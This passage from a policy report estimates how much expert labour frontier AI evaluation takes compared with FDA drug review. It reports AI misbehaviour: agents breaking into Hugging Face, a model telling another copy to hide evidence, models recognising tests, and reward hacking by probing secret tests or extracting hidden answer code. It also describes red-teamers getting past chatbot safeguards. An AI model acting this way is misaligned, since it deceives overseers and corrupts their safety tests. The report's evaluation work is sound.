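An AI agency would also have fewer qualified people to recruit. The FDA can hire from hospitals, universities and many drug companies, and physicians and statisticians can learn much of what they need outside the industry. Most researchers who can evaluate frontier models already work for the few companies that build them. Some would accept lower pay for public service, as many FDA reviewers do, but an agency that took 5 to 18 months to hire them would probably lose some before they started.

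## How much expert labour goes into assessing a frontier model now?

Unlike the FDA, people who test frontier models don't have to report their hours, and public accounts of their work tend to give the size of a team or the length of a project, but seldom both. As a result, there is no average number of hours per model to compare with the 7,849 hours for a novel drug.

Apollo Research, a group that studies whether AI models covertly work against their developers, provides one of the few cases with figures for both staff and duration. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced in November that six Apollo staff would work inside OpenAI for four months. If all six work full time, that is 24 person-months, or two FTEs. At 4,160 paid hours, the project would take about half the labour of the direct review of a novel drug, and the team will examine only one kind of risk.

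### Government testers

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) is one of the largest government bodies that test AI models. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that it had roughly 100 employees in May, from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies. AISI's website lists more than 100 technical staff and also mentions policy, operations and strategy teams, so its total is probably somewhat higher than the newspaper's figure.

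AISI receives £66 million a year, or about $88 million. Dividing that by 100 technical staff gives $880,000 each, compared with about $341,000 per FTE in the FDA's drug programme. AISI's budget also covers its other staff and its research, so the gap doesn't mean that AISI pays more. The technical staff don't spend all their time on new models either. Some look for ways to keep AI systems under human control or to help society cope with them, and the website doesn't show how many people do each job.

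The British government announced an extra £120 million for AISI in October, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. If spread over three years, the money would raise the institute's annual funding by about 60 percent. Professional Security's *Budget comments* reports that the same budget set aside £40 million for a separate unit to investigate incidents in which AI agents go rogue. That unit may compete with AISI for the same specialists.

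The US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is much smaller. The New York Times put its 2026 funding at about $10 million, while IFP, a Washington think tank, gives its operating budget as $15 million, which it considers too little for the job. At the FDA's cost per FTE, those sums would pay for 29 to 44 people. These headcounts only illustrate the size of the budget, because CAISI also has to pay for computing.

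In July, Representative Jay Obernolte proposed raising CAISI's funding to $100 million and then withdrew the amendment. He said it wasn't possible to know exactly what the center would need, according to FedScoop. He had no timesheet data like the FDA's to base an estimate on. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the committee, said she would have supported the increase.

CAISI's published work reveals little about how much expert labour its assessments take. Its parent agency, NIST, lists an April 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro and, on a later page, an assessment of GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June. Both models are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run them, so CAISI could test them without the developers' help. On 30 June, Senator Ted Budd's office announced that he had asked two White House officials to have the center resume publishing its findings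 on frontier models (*Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Without those findings, outsiders can't tell how much work CAISI does on American models before release.

The European Union's AI Office employs more than 140 people, but only a little over 40 work in its AI safety unit. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* cites Henna Virkkunen, a senior commissioner, as saying that most of the unit's staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. She was answering a member of the European Parliament who had asked whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules after the revelations about Mythos.

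Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports that the safety and compliance units have 71 people in total, with about 40 more posts expected in 2027. If the Commission fills them all and nobody leaves, the units will have about 111 people. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that Pour Demain, a think tank, has recommended at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The office has struggled to recruit before. When it had about 125 staff, it still lacked a head for the safety unit and a lead scientific adviser to evaluate models, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*.

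| Body | Total staff | Technical staff | Annual budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Over 100 | Over 100 | £66 million |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | – | – | $10–15 million |
| EU AI Office | Over 140 | Most of the 40 or so in the safety unit | – |

AISI's technical staff and the EU safety unit together have roughly 140 people. The four FDA offices that supply most of the drug center's scientific reviewers have about 2,620 full-time-equivalent staff working on prescription drugs. But those offices handle thousands of submissions a year, while only a handful of companies release frontier models, so the totals don't show whether either group has too many or too few people.

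### Independent evaluators

Outside government, a few small organisations do most of the independent testing that developers invite. The best known is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do on their own. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* also lists Apollo and Transluce, and describes most evaluators as nonprofits that nobody has yet worked out how to fund. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that evaluators need "a viable business model".

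In December 2024, Apollo Research (2024) reported adding five full-time staff in six months, and its leaders were spending much of their time raising money. It is sending six people to OpenAI, more than it hired in those six months. METR has six employees working at Anthropic and has agreed to assess OpenAI's models too. Evaluators this small can't easily assess a third or fourth developer's models in the same depth without hiring.

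A developer's own staff probably do most of the work of testing a model. None of these figures include that work, just as the FDA's hours exclude the work of the company that ran the trials.

### What evaluators do

An evaluation usually starts with a question about danger, such as whether a model could break into a company's network. Evaluators turn the question into tasks they can score, try to get the model's best performance on them, and decide what the results mean. The table divides this work into six parts.

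| Part of the work | What people do | What they can reuse for the next model |
|---|---|---|
| Building tasks | Write the problems, set up the computer systems the model will use, and decide what counts as success | Most of it, until the tasks become too easy |
| Timing people | Have skilled people attempt the same tasks, to show how hard they are | All of it, while the tasks stay the same |
| Elicitation | Adjust prompts, tools and settings to get the model's best performance | Software and some methods |
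| Running tests | Repeat each task enough times to trust the result, and fix technical faults | Software |
| Reading transcripts | Check how the model reached its result | Search tools and lists of warning signs |
| Writing the judgement | Weigh the results against the safeguards and explain the remaining doubts | Definitions and the form of the report |

One of AISI's tests is a 32-step attack on a corporate network. The New York Times reports that a skilled human hacker would usually need 20 hours to finish it, and that models from Anthropic and OpenAI were much quicker. Readers who have never attacked a network need the human time to judge how hard the 32 steps are.

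Tasks and human timings take a lot of expert time to produce but little to reuse. If three hackers each spent 20 hours on the attack, AISI would need 60 hours of expert time to set the human benchmark, or six hours per model if it used the result for ten models. Once several models can finish the attack every time, though, the test no longer distinguishes between them, and AISI has to build and time a harder one. AISI also gives away much of its testing software, including a toolkit called Inspect, so other evaluators don't have to write their own.

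Elicitation matters because a badly prompted model may look harmless. The New York Times watched four AISI experts try to get a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax. The chatbot refused direct requests, so they used an algorithm to send it thousands of automated questions, and it eventually gave them a list of materials and a recipe. AISI can use the same algorithm on another model. But AISI also tells the companies what it finds so that they can fix the weakness, and a method that worked in May might fail in October, in which case its staff have to look for a new one.

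Reading transcripts is slow for a similar reason. A model can score well by cheating, a problem common enough that CAISI has written about it. A model may also recognise a test and behave better than it would in real use, which AISI is studying. Evaluators therefore read the model's actions and, if the developer allows it, its "chain of thought", the working it writes out before it answers. Software can sort through thousands of transcripts, but a person still has to decide whether an odd one reveals a fault in the model or in the test.

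### Two AISI tests

Of the documented cases, AISI's work on Anthropic's Mythos Preview is the closest to a premarket review. AISI was the only government body outside the United States given access for safety testing, and it released its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model in April. AISI may have had the model before the announcement, so the assessment may have taken longer than six days. The New York Times doesn't report how many testers took part or how many hours they worked.

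AISI worked without some of the evidence a drug reviewer would expect. Its researchers don't receive information about how developers train and build the leading models, so they mainly study how a finished model behaves. That saves reading time, but AISI can't check whether training has given a model behaviours that the tests didn't reveal.

The newspaper also reports that in another AISI test, in spring 2026, the institute's red team got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model and obtained hacking tips in about six hours. The article doesn't give the number of people involved, and the six hours exclude any time they had already spent developing their methods. The speed of a successful attack is also a poor guide to the labour in a full assessment, because showing that a determined attacker couldn't find any weakness would take far longer than finding one, if it is possible at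 all.

### METR's two reviews at Anthropic

METR published several assessments of Anthropic in autumn 2026, of widely varying depth. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined one part of Anthropic's August report on the dangers of its own models. They called their review "relatively lightweight". They relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it removed nothing. Three people signed the review, but we can't work out their hours from that, just as we can't from the four names on the Romvimza safety memo.

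The other project, METR's investigation of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, was much larger. It took 11 weeks, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* On 15 October, three weeks before METR published, Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that the team has six people, with company hardware, office space and internal tools.

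Multiplying six people by 11 weeks would probably give the wrong total. The investigation seems to have begun in August, some weeks before Anthropic announced the access, and the six may have had other work. Colleagues outside the building may also have contributed.

The METR team compared benchmark scores over time and estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). It also interviewed employees and studied informal Slack polls. Staff who used the most capable internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive on average. That figure is much weaker evidence than the benchmark trend, because people are poor judges of how long a job would have taken them without help. But METR had to weigh it, since benchmarks don't measure how researchers spend their day.

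Much of the evidence allowed more than one interpretation. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that METR's researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain how to read it. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but readers can't check much of the reasoning behind them.

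Alongside the investigation, METR reviewed the automated research section of Anthropic's August report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning. A developer could dispute that, but a regulator would want to hear about this kind of disagreement. METR had seen a private version of the report and a great deal of unpublished data before raising it.

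Neither METR review assessed a product about to go on sale. The larger one included models that Anthropic hadn't released and covered how the whole company worked, so the labour it took can't be used directly as a figure for "hours per release".

### Assessors inside OpenAI

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside groups in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It had been under pressure since the summer, when its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Evaluators call the arrangement "embedded" because their staff work on the developer's premises, with access to some of its internal systems.

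| Assessor | What it will study | People | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their developers' control, and whether OpenAI would notice | 6 | 4 months |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and the systems that monitor models | – | – |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar faults | – | 6 weeks |
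| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | – | – |

Apollo will test four claims: that training didn't encourage subversion, that strong tests don't provoke it, that models haven't attempted it in use inside OpenAI, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. For the first stage, OpenAI is providing selected models, versions saved during training, training data, records of suspicious behaviour and researchers who can explain them. Apollo will write two reports. Like an FDA reviewer, its team starts from the developer's claims and looks for evidence against them.

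METR will search samples from a reinforcement learning run for misbehaviour that OpenAI's own monitors may have missed, and within agreed limits it can choose what to look for. In this stage of training, a model tries many tasks and is rewarded for success, so it can learn to cheat if cheating earns the reward.

Goodfire's project is harder to count as outside assessment. OpenAI's researchers are the main audience for its findings, though it will publish some. Mowshowitz thought it looked a lot like contract work (*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026). An estimate of independent labour should probably leave the project out, just as a count of FDA reviewers leaves out a drug company's consultants.

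The evaluators wanted to work inside the companies because tests of finished models had missed too much. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains that outsiders often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before release. A model can do damage earlier, while the developer is using it internally, and the risk also depends on how well the developer monitors it. Apollo argues that testing the final version couldn't have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development.

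Embedded work is more like the FDA's oversight of human trials than its review of an application. Trial oversight continues whether or not a company has a product ready to sell, and an embedded team's workload depends on how many developers it covers and how long it stays.

### Time spent getting access

FDA reviewers can refuse to file an incomplete application, but evaluators inside an AI company have to spend some of their time negotiating for what they need. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives unusually detailed terms for one such arrangement. Transluce's staff can ask for more access during their six weeks at OpenAI, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. OpenAI must also approve each person Transluce sends, and can ask Transluce to redact confidential information.

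Transluce may examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish results about such models. The unredacted findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Some of the most useful work may therefore never be published, and an estimate of Transluce's labour based on its publications would be too low. Transluce isn't taking payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI will cover computing costs and provide equipment and workspace.

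Critics objected most to the limits on talking to OpenAI employees. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and none could read OpenAI's Slack, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo can publish what it learns from staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

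OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them. Von Arx has the stronger case on this point, because an outsider may need weeks of reading to find out which test is unreliable when an employee may know in five minutes. Six people with restricted access can't do as much as six with full access, even if they record the same hours.

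Fear could also limit how freely employees talk with outside evaluators. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, told CNBC or wrote publicly that they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed that account.

### Legal duties and voluntary promises

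At the end of 2026, the EU has the clearest legal power to examine a frontier model. Since 2 August, the European Commission has been able to demand documents, get access to general-purpose models to evaluate them, and order a company to reduce risks. It can also fine companies up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026).

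The Commission doesn't have to use this power on every model, and developers don't have to wait for an evaluation before releasing a model. The law therefore sets no minimum amount of expert labour per model, and the AI Office could choose not to examine any.

In Britain, AISI has no regulatory power and depends on companies' cooperation. In late November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, asked AI companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. AISI will also publish details of proposed international standards. A company could legally decline the offer, though it might be embarrassed to do so.

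American testing is voluntary too, according to NIST's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI)*. Illinois will require audits from 2028, so its law doesn't yet create work for auditors. California is instead using a lawsuit, which can punish a company for poor testing but doesn't provide any evaluators. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general sued OpenAI in November over the Hugging Face break-in, which he described as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control".

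Much of the recent growth in outside assessment comes from developers' promises. In September, six large companies signed a White House accord, agreeing to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Anthropic and OpenAI had already gone further, promising to give outsiders the kind of access employees have.

Anthropic has since created three levels of access. Groups at the lowest level, such as the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need permission to publish, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Evaluators at the middle level see more and can publish without approval. METR was the only evaluator at the highest level in October. It can publish without Anthropic's consent, and Anthropic can ask for redactions only in certain categories, such as customer data and details of a model's design. Anthropic's *An update on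 independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should have expertise in frontier models and hold no equity in the company they assess.

OpenAI's pilots fall short of what its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of evaluators and noted that OpenAI had invited them voluntarily, but concluded that the evaluators don't have employee-level access. Transluce said the same of its own terms, though it had good reason to be polite about OpenAI as its host.

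Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow their six-week pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, but they haven't settled the details. No law obliges OpenAI to continue with such projects. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (September 2026) warned that they might achieve little if evaluators had too few resources or developers ignored their findings.

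## What would make a model take more or fewer reviewer hours than a drug?

A frontier model would probably take more reviewer hours than a drug if evaluators had to build and run the tests, and might take fewer if developers had to supply finished evidence. The FDA's average of 7,849 direct hours for a novel product is for a review in which the company has already run the trials, the reviewers know what the drug is for, and the product will stay the same after approval. Frontier models meet none of those conditions at present. But they don't require factory inspections, and a computer can repeat many of the tests overnight.

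### Who produces the evidence

Drug companies run their own trials, and the FDA's reviewer hours don't include that work. An AI evaluator often has to build and run the tests as well as judge the results. In those cases, assessing a model would take more hours than reviewing a drug, even if judging the evidence took the same time.

The AI Now Institute considers drug review strong partly because the maker has to prove its product safe. FDA staff and the company agree on "end points", the measurements that will decide whether a trial has succeeded, so reviewers know what to look for when the file arrives. AI developers tend to offer red-teaming results instead, and AI Now objects that they choose their own metrics and methods. A reviewer of these results first has to work out whether the tests measured anything useful.

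A regulator could reduce its own hours by making developers test to an agreed standard and then reviewing the results. METR already does some work of this kind, and its June progress report lists reviews of companies' own risk assessments alongside its tests of models (METR, 2026). But somebody has to write the standard first. The 7,849 hours don't include that work, and the FDA has had decades to develop its methods.

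Drug reviewers can use established measures of harm, as Carpenter and Ezell noted, but AI evaluators mostly lack them. In partial reply, AI Now cites Amy Kapczynski, an adviser to its project, who has written that people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to study them. If AI followed the same course, the first reviews would take the most hours, and later ones could use tests that developers had been forced to improve.

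The FDA can re-analyse a company's trial data but can't sensibly repeat the trial. If an AI developer hands over its tests along with its results, an evaluator can rerun a sample in days and see whether the scores match. The Ada Lovelace Institute wanted regulators to examine critical safety evidence directly, with third-party help, because it found that independent evaluations were consistently better than companies' own across industries. Rerunning a sample would partly meet that demand with much less labour than building every test from scratch.

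### Named uses and open-ended ones

Reviewers assess a drug for a named use, so they know which patients matter and what to compare the drug with. A base model has no named use to limit the review, which is why AI Now preferred FDA-style review for finished applications. The Ada Lovelace Institute expected regulators to need new, exploratory methods for some risks. Exploratory work can take any number of hours because evaluators can't tell when they have looked everywhere.

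Drug review has a similar gap, however, because American doctors may legally prescribe an approved drug for uses the FDA never reviewed. An AI regulator could likewise limit its review to a short list of severe dangers, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. The Ada Lovelace Institute recommended that existing agencies for each sector approve particular uses according to their risk. That would spread the work across more agencies but might not reduce it.

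Adding one use to a drug that reviewers already know takes roughly 740 direct hours, based on FDA averages. Adding one danger to a model assessment could take more. Apollo's six people at OpenAI would be paid for about 4,160 hours to study a single kind of risk, if they all work full time. Five projects of that size would take 20,800 paid hours, almost the same as the estimated 20,700 for a novel drug once leave, training and other work are included. Apollo's project is an early one, so a second team might work faster, but a review that covers only a few dangers could still take many hours.

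The FDA has to decide whether a drug works, but under most proposals for frontier models, evaluators would decide only whether the model is dangerous. They could then skip much of the work that clinical and statistical reviewers do on benefits. AI Now objects that a regulator can't decide whether harms are acceptable without evidence of the benefits, and that policymakers have paid too little attention to whether AI products work. Assessing benefits would add hours, and these would be hard to limit for a general-purpose model because the evaluators would again have to choose which uses to study.

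A model would also take fewer hours to review because every copy of its files is the same, so nobody has to check its purity or shelf life. The FDA's Office of Pharmaceutical Quality, which reviews manufacturing, has 443 of the roughly 2,620 FTEs in the four main drug review offices, or 17 percent. But a thief who copies a model's files has a working model, so an AI regulator might have to employ security inspectors in place of the FDA's chemists.

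### Updates and change plans

AI Now describes a drug as a fixed object, whereas developers change their models after release, sometimes often. Reviewer hours for a model are therefore hard to predict, because they depend on how the regulator classifies each update.

The table uses the example of a developer that releases one new model and five updates in a year. It assumes that reviewing the new model takes 4,969 hours, the FDA's average for an original application of any kind, and it applies the FDA's averages to the updates too.

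| How the regulator treats each update | Hours per update | Hours for all five | Addition to the work on the new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| As an original application | 4,969 | 24,845 | 500% |
| As an efficacy supplement | 741 | 3,705 | 75% |
| As a manufacturing supplement | 74 | 370 | 7% |

Testing only step-changes, as David Sacks prefers, would remove most updates from the list, but someone has to establish that an update isn't a step-change. The regulator saves the hours if it lets the developer decide, but then it has to trust the answer. To decide for itself, the regulator would need its staff to run at least a few tests on every version.

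The FDA can authorise some changes to the AI in a medical device in advance. It had authorised 1,614 devices containing AI by September 2026, and the annual number rose from 18 in 2016 to 335 in 2025 (Baser, 2026, *Faster but Not Truer, Part 2*). Makers often want to retrain the software as they collect more data, which could mean a new application for each significant change. Since December 2022, the law has let a maker include a "predetermined change control plan" in its application. The plan describes the intended changes, how the maker will develop and test them, and their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can carry out those changes without applying again.

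This moves reviewer time to the start of the process. If checking a plan took 300 hours and reviewing each update without one took 74, the plan would save time from the fifth update onwards. If reviewing each update took 741 hours, it would save time from the first.

The Ada Lovelace Institute made a similar proposal for foundation models, asking developers to document and share the modifications they plan or can foresee. This may work less well for foundation models than for devices. About three-quarters of the authorised AI devices are in radiology, where software usually has a narrow job, such as marking a suspicious area on a scan, and the maker can test each new version on a fixed set of images. The institute warned that foundation models can improve suddenly and sometimes unpredictably. A change plan could reasonably cover a faster version of a model or a repair to a known fault, provided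 the developer repeated the agreed tests and the scores stayed within set limits, but it would be a poor way to handle retraining that might give the model a new ability.

Critics such as Thierer and Chilson oppose licensing as a whole, so a better classification of updates wouldn't satisfy them. But advocates can answer the complaint that FDA-style review is too burdensome. AI Now points out that the FDA can adjust the rigor of an evaluation to suit the product. The Ada Lovelace Institute accepts that the cost of compliance could drive out smaller developers, and suggests lighter requirements for companies with fewer users. Both ideas would lower the average reviewer hours per model. They would also make that average less informative, as the FDA's is when it covers both major drugs and ready-mixed vasopressin.

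### Contact before release

Outside evaluators often first see a model shortly before release, whereas FDA reviewers have years of contact with a drug. In June 2026, METR (2026) published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, for which OpenAI had provided the final version of the model, another version that OpenAI called "railfree", the model's raw chain of thought, a guide to setting up OpenAI's coding software, and updated answers to a risk questionnaire.

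That was enough for METR to test what the model could do, but not to show whether training was making models behave better or merely teaching them to avoid detection. METR considered that question impossible to answer in a traditional pre-release evaluation, because answering it requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

Evaluators start late and do almost none of the earlier work, which keeps their recorded hours low. A regulator that wanted to know models as well as the FDA knows drugs would have to do that work too, and it could take more hours than the final review. The FDA spends about twice as long overseeing human trials as it does on original applications. Evaluators who had watched a model develop would need less time to understand the finished version, which would offset some of the added hours.

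The Ada Lovelace Institute recommended that regulators require developers to notify them of large training runs and share information about them. Reading a notice takes little time compared with continuous oversight, and the early warning would let evaluators prepare harder tests before the model arrives.

The FDA is moving towards even closer contact. The Decoder's *FDA bets on AI and cloud monitoring for clinical trials* reports that AstraZeneca and Amgen have joined a pilot in which the agency receives data directly from ongoing trials. Jeremy Walsh, then the FDA's head of AI, estimated that this could shorten trials by 20 to 40 percent. Even if trials get shorter, reviewers may well spend more hours on each drug, because somebody at the FDA has to watch the data and decide when a fever or a shrinking tumour means something.

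### Tests that wear out

AI evaluators have to replace a test of dangerous abilities once models complete every task in it, whereas a good measure in medicine can last for decades. Doctors would keep measuring tumour shrinkage even if a new cancer drug shrank every tumour.

Harder tests can take many more expert hours, as METR's best-known measure shows. METR times skilled people on software tasks, then estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in human time, that the model completes half the time. One estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was above 270 hours, far beyond the range in which METR trusts its current tasks. Timing one expert on a single 270-hour task would take almost seven working weeks. Timing three would take 810 hours, which is more than the FDA spends on the average efficacy supplement, and a reliable test needs many tasks.

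Reuse therefore saves more time the longer a test remains useful. A set of tasks that took 3,000 hours to build would add 300 hours to each assessment if evaluators used it for ten models, but 1,000 hours if it became too easy after three. Repairs would add more, because models find faults in the test software that its developers missed, and a fault that lets one model reach the answer without doing the work will probably let the next one do so too.

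A regulator could keep its hours down by running the same tests on every model long after they had stopped being informative. AI Now's warning about "check-box certification" applies here. Developers would know what the tests involved and could prepare for them, and the low hours would look like efficiency. Drug companies also know their trial end points in advance, but they still have to meet them in real patients.

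### Models that recognise a test

A model can behave differently when it recognises a test. A drug molecule can't react to being in a trial, although patients and doctors may behave differently if they know who is receiving the drug.

METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol show substantial awareness of its situation and reason about the test environment. OpenAI also told METR about incidents during its own use of the model, including attempts by the model to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. Evaluators who find such signs need more hours to make the tests resemble ordinary use, read the model's reasoning for evidence that it recognised the tests, and compare the results with the company's internal records.

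A model with few signs of misbehaviour could give evaluators more to investigate, unlike a drug with few side effects, which gives its safety reviewers less. METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol's faults were fairly obvious and that OpenAI had caught and reported them. It said it could become more worried if later models showed far fewer faults, because those models might have learned to avoid detection.

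METR didn't publish how much staff time any of this took, but it clearly adds reviewer hours for a model, since drug review has no equivalent to checking whether the product has changed its behaviour for the reviewer.

### How much time Elsa saves the FDA

AI may reduce the labour of drug review too. In May 2025, the FDA announced that it had finished a pilot of generative AI with its scientific reviewers. Jinzhong Liu, a deputy director in the drug center, said the AI let him do in minutes review tasks that used to take three days. The law firm King & Spalding noted in *FDA Announces Completion of AI-Assisted Scientific Review Pilot* (2025) that the agency had given little detail about the pilot. The FDA launched Elsa, its internal AI assistant, in June.

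Walsh said that more than 80 percent of staff regularly used generative AI by April 2026, up from about 1 percent in early 2025. Early pilots reportedly cut some administrative tasks from ten days to 20 minutes. In May, the FDA released Elsa 4.0 and began connecting it to HALO, a new platform that combines applications and other data from more than 40 sources. Staff previously had to upload documents to each chat.

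FDA officials gave a more useful figure at a conference that month. According to Skadden's *Report From FDLI Annual Meeting*, they said staff used to spend about half their time gathering information for reviews from guidance, regulatory history and companies' submissions. So even if Elsa did all the gathering instantly, it would save reviewers only about half their time.

They would also have to check Elsa's output. In June 2025, *FDA's Elsa AI tool gets mixed response from some staff* (Al-Faruque, 2025) reported that staff found it accurate and helpful in some cases and wrong in others. The next month, several employees told CNN that it invented studies or misrepresented real ones. One of them said, "Anything that you don't have time to double-check is unreliable," as quoted in The Decoder's *FDA is using an AI system that staff say frequently invents*. According to Gizmodo, Elsa gave wrong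 answers when staff asked how many drugs of a certain class the FDA had approved for children.

Agency officials said in June that Elsa could not hallucinate when it worked from a library of documents, RAPS reported. Walsh later acknowledged to CNN that it could, like other language models. *US Food and Drug Administration Shifts to AI-Enhanced Regulatory Review* (Athni, 2026) reports that the FDA has since replaced Elsa's underlying model, Anthropic's Claude, with Google's Gemini. The early error reports may therefore not describe the version reviewers use now.

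*Semantic Search of FDA Guidance Documents Using Generative AI* (Proestel, Jeng and colleagues, 2025), a study by the FDA and IBM, tested a related tool built on GPT-4 Turbo. The tool answered 112 questions about the FDA's published guidance, and three clinicians scored the answers. About 70 percent were fully correct, 17 percent were correct but incomplete, and 13 percent contained an error or nothing relevant. The tool failed on four of the nine questions whose answers were in tables.

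Only one of the 15 failures was an outright invention. In eight, the software had retrieved the wrong document or the wrong passage. It cited the right document 89 percent of the time, so the researchers thought it could help staff find a source but shouldn't answer for them. The models compared dated from 2023, and newer ones would probably do better. The result still shows why such software can save staff search time without removing their need to read the source.

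Time savings measured elsewhere are smaller than those the FDA claims. *Assessment of the Efficiency of a ChatGPT-Based Tool, MyGenAssist* compared 74 cases that staff in a drug company's safety department documented with an AI tool and 48 that they documented without it. After adjusting for differences between the cases, the study estimated that the tool cut the time per case by 23 percent, with a confidence interval from 14 to 33 percent.

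Baser cites a comparison, so far published only as a conference abstract, of three ways to review 234 publications.

| Who did the work | Time saved | Share of relevant material found |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | – | 89% |
| People with AI | 51% | 81% |
| AI alone | 81% | 48% |

People who used AI halved their time but missed somewhat more of the relevant material. AI alone saved more time but missed over half of that material, which would be unacceptable in a safety review.

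The next table gives a rough estimate for drug review based on these results. It applies each saving to half of the 7,849 hours, on the assumption that gathering information takes half the time.

| Saving on gathering | Direct hours left | Reduction in the whole review |
|---|---|---|
| 23%, as in the drug safety department | About 6,900 | 12% |
| 51%, as in the review of publications | About 5,800 | 26% |
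| Over 99%, as in the FDA's ten-day example | About 3,900 | 50% |

None of the three savings comes from reviewing a new drug, but the first two came from comparisons with people who did the same kind of work without AI. A reduction of 12 to 26 percent is therefore a more sensible assumption than 50 percent. We can't yet tell from the FDA's published hours how much time AI saves its reviewers, because the latest average covers three years and includes less than four months with Elsa.

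The other half of the review may be harder to automate. Steven Musser, an FDA official who spoke at the May conference, said AI doesn't judge the quality of scientific evidence. It might report that 100 papers found a substance dangerous and three did not, without indicating that the three were better studies. Its answers can also change from one query to the next.

Athni suggests that AI could lengthen reviews. Because Elsa is connected to so much of the agency's data, an error in one search could spread into later work, and staff would have to trace and correct it. Reviewers who rely on summaries may also lose practice at reading the original evidence, which would make them worse at spotting errors. The FDA replies that human experts verify every input, analysis and output in Elsa. If they do, that verification also takes staff time, and the agency hasn't said how much.

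Companies' use of AI could also increase the FDA's workload. Baser found that drug companies and their suppliers reported time savings of 40 to 97 percent in regulatory writing, though none had compared the tool with people doing the same work at the same time. If writing takes much less time, companies may send the FDA more pages, and reading them could take up some of the hours that Elsa saved reviewers.

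How quickly the FDA will proceed is also uncertain. Makary, Walsh and acting chief information officer Sridhar Mantha have all left. The acting commissioner says AI remains a priority, but Bilodeau (2026), in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*, reports doubts about who now leads AI work across the agency.

### Automating model evaluation

Model evaluation is easier to automate than drug review because the model and many of its tests are software. METR has released Hawk, a free platform for running evaluations at very large scale, and at least one government unit uses it. Once a test exists, running it 10,000 times takes computing power and money but few extra staff hours, although people still have to find out what happened in those runs.

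If each of the 10,000 records took 15 minutes to read, reading them all would take 2,500 hours. If software marked 2 percent as suspicious and people read those, plus a random 1 percent of the rest, they would need about 75 hours. If the model cheated more and the software marked 20 percent, they would need about 520 hours. The model that cheated more would take about seven times as much reading as the other, even though both went through the same automated tests.

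METR faced this kind of problem with GPT-5.6 Sol, which had a higher detected rate of cheating than any other public model METR had tested with the same basic agent software. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a fault in the test or breaks the rules of the task. In one task, the model hid code in its early submissions to learn about the secret tests that would score its final answer. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

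The estimated time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR counted those runs.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | – |

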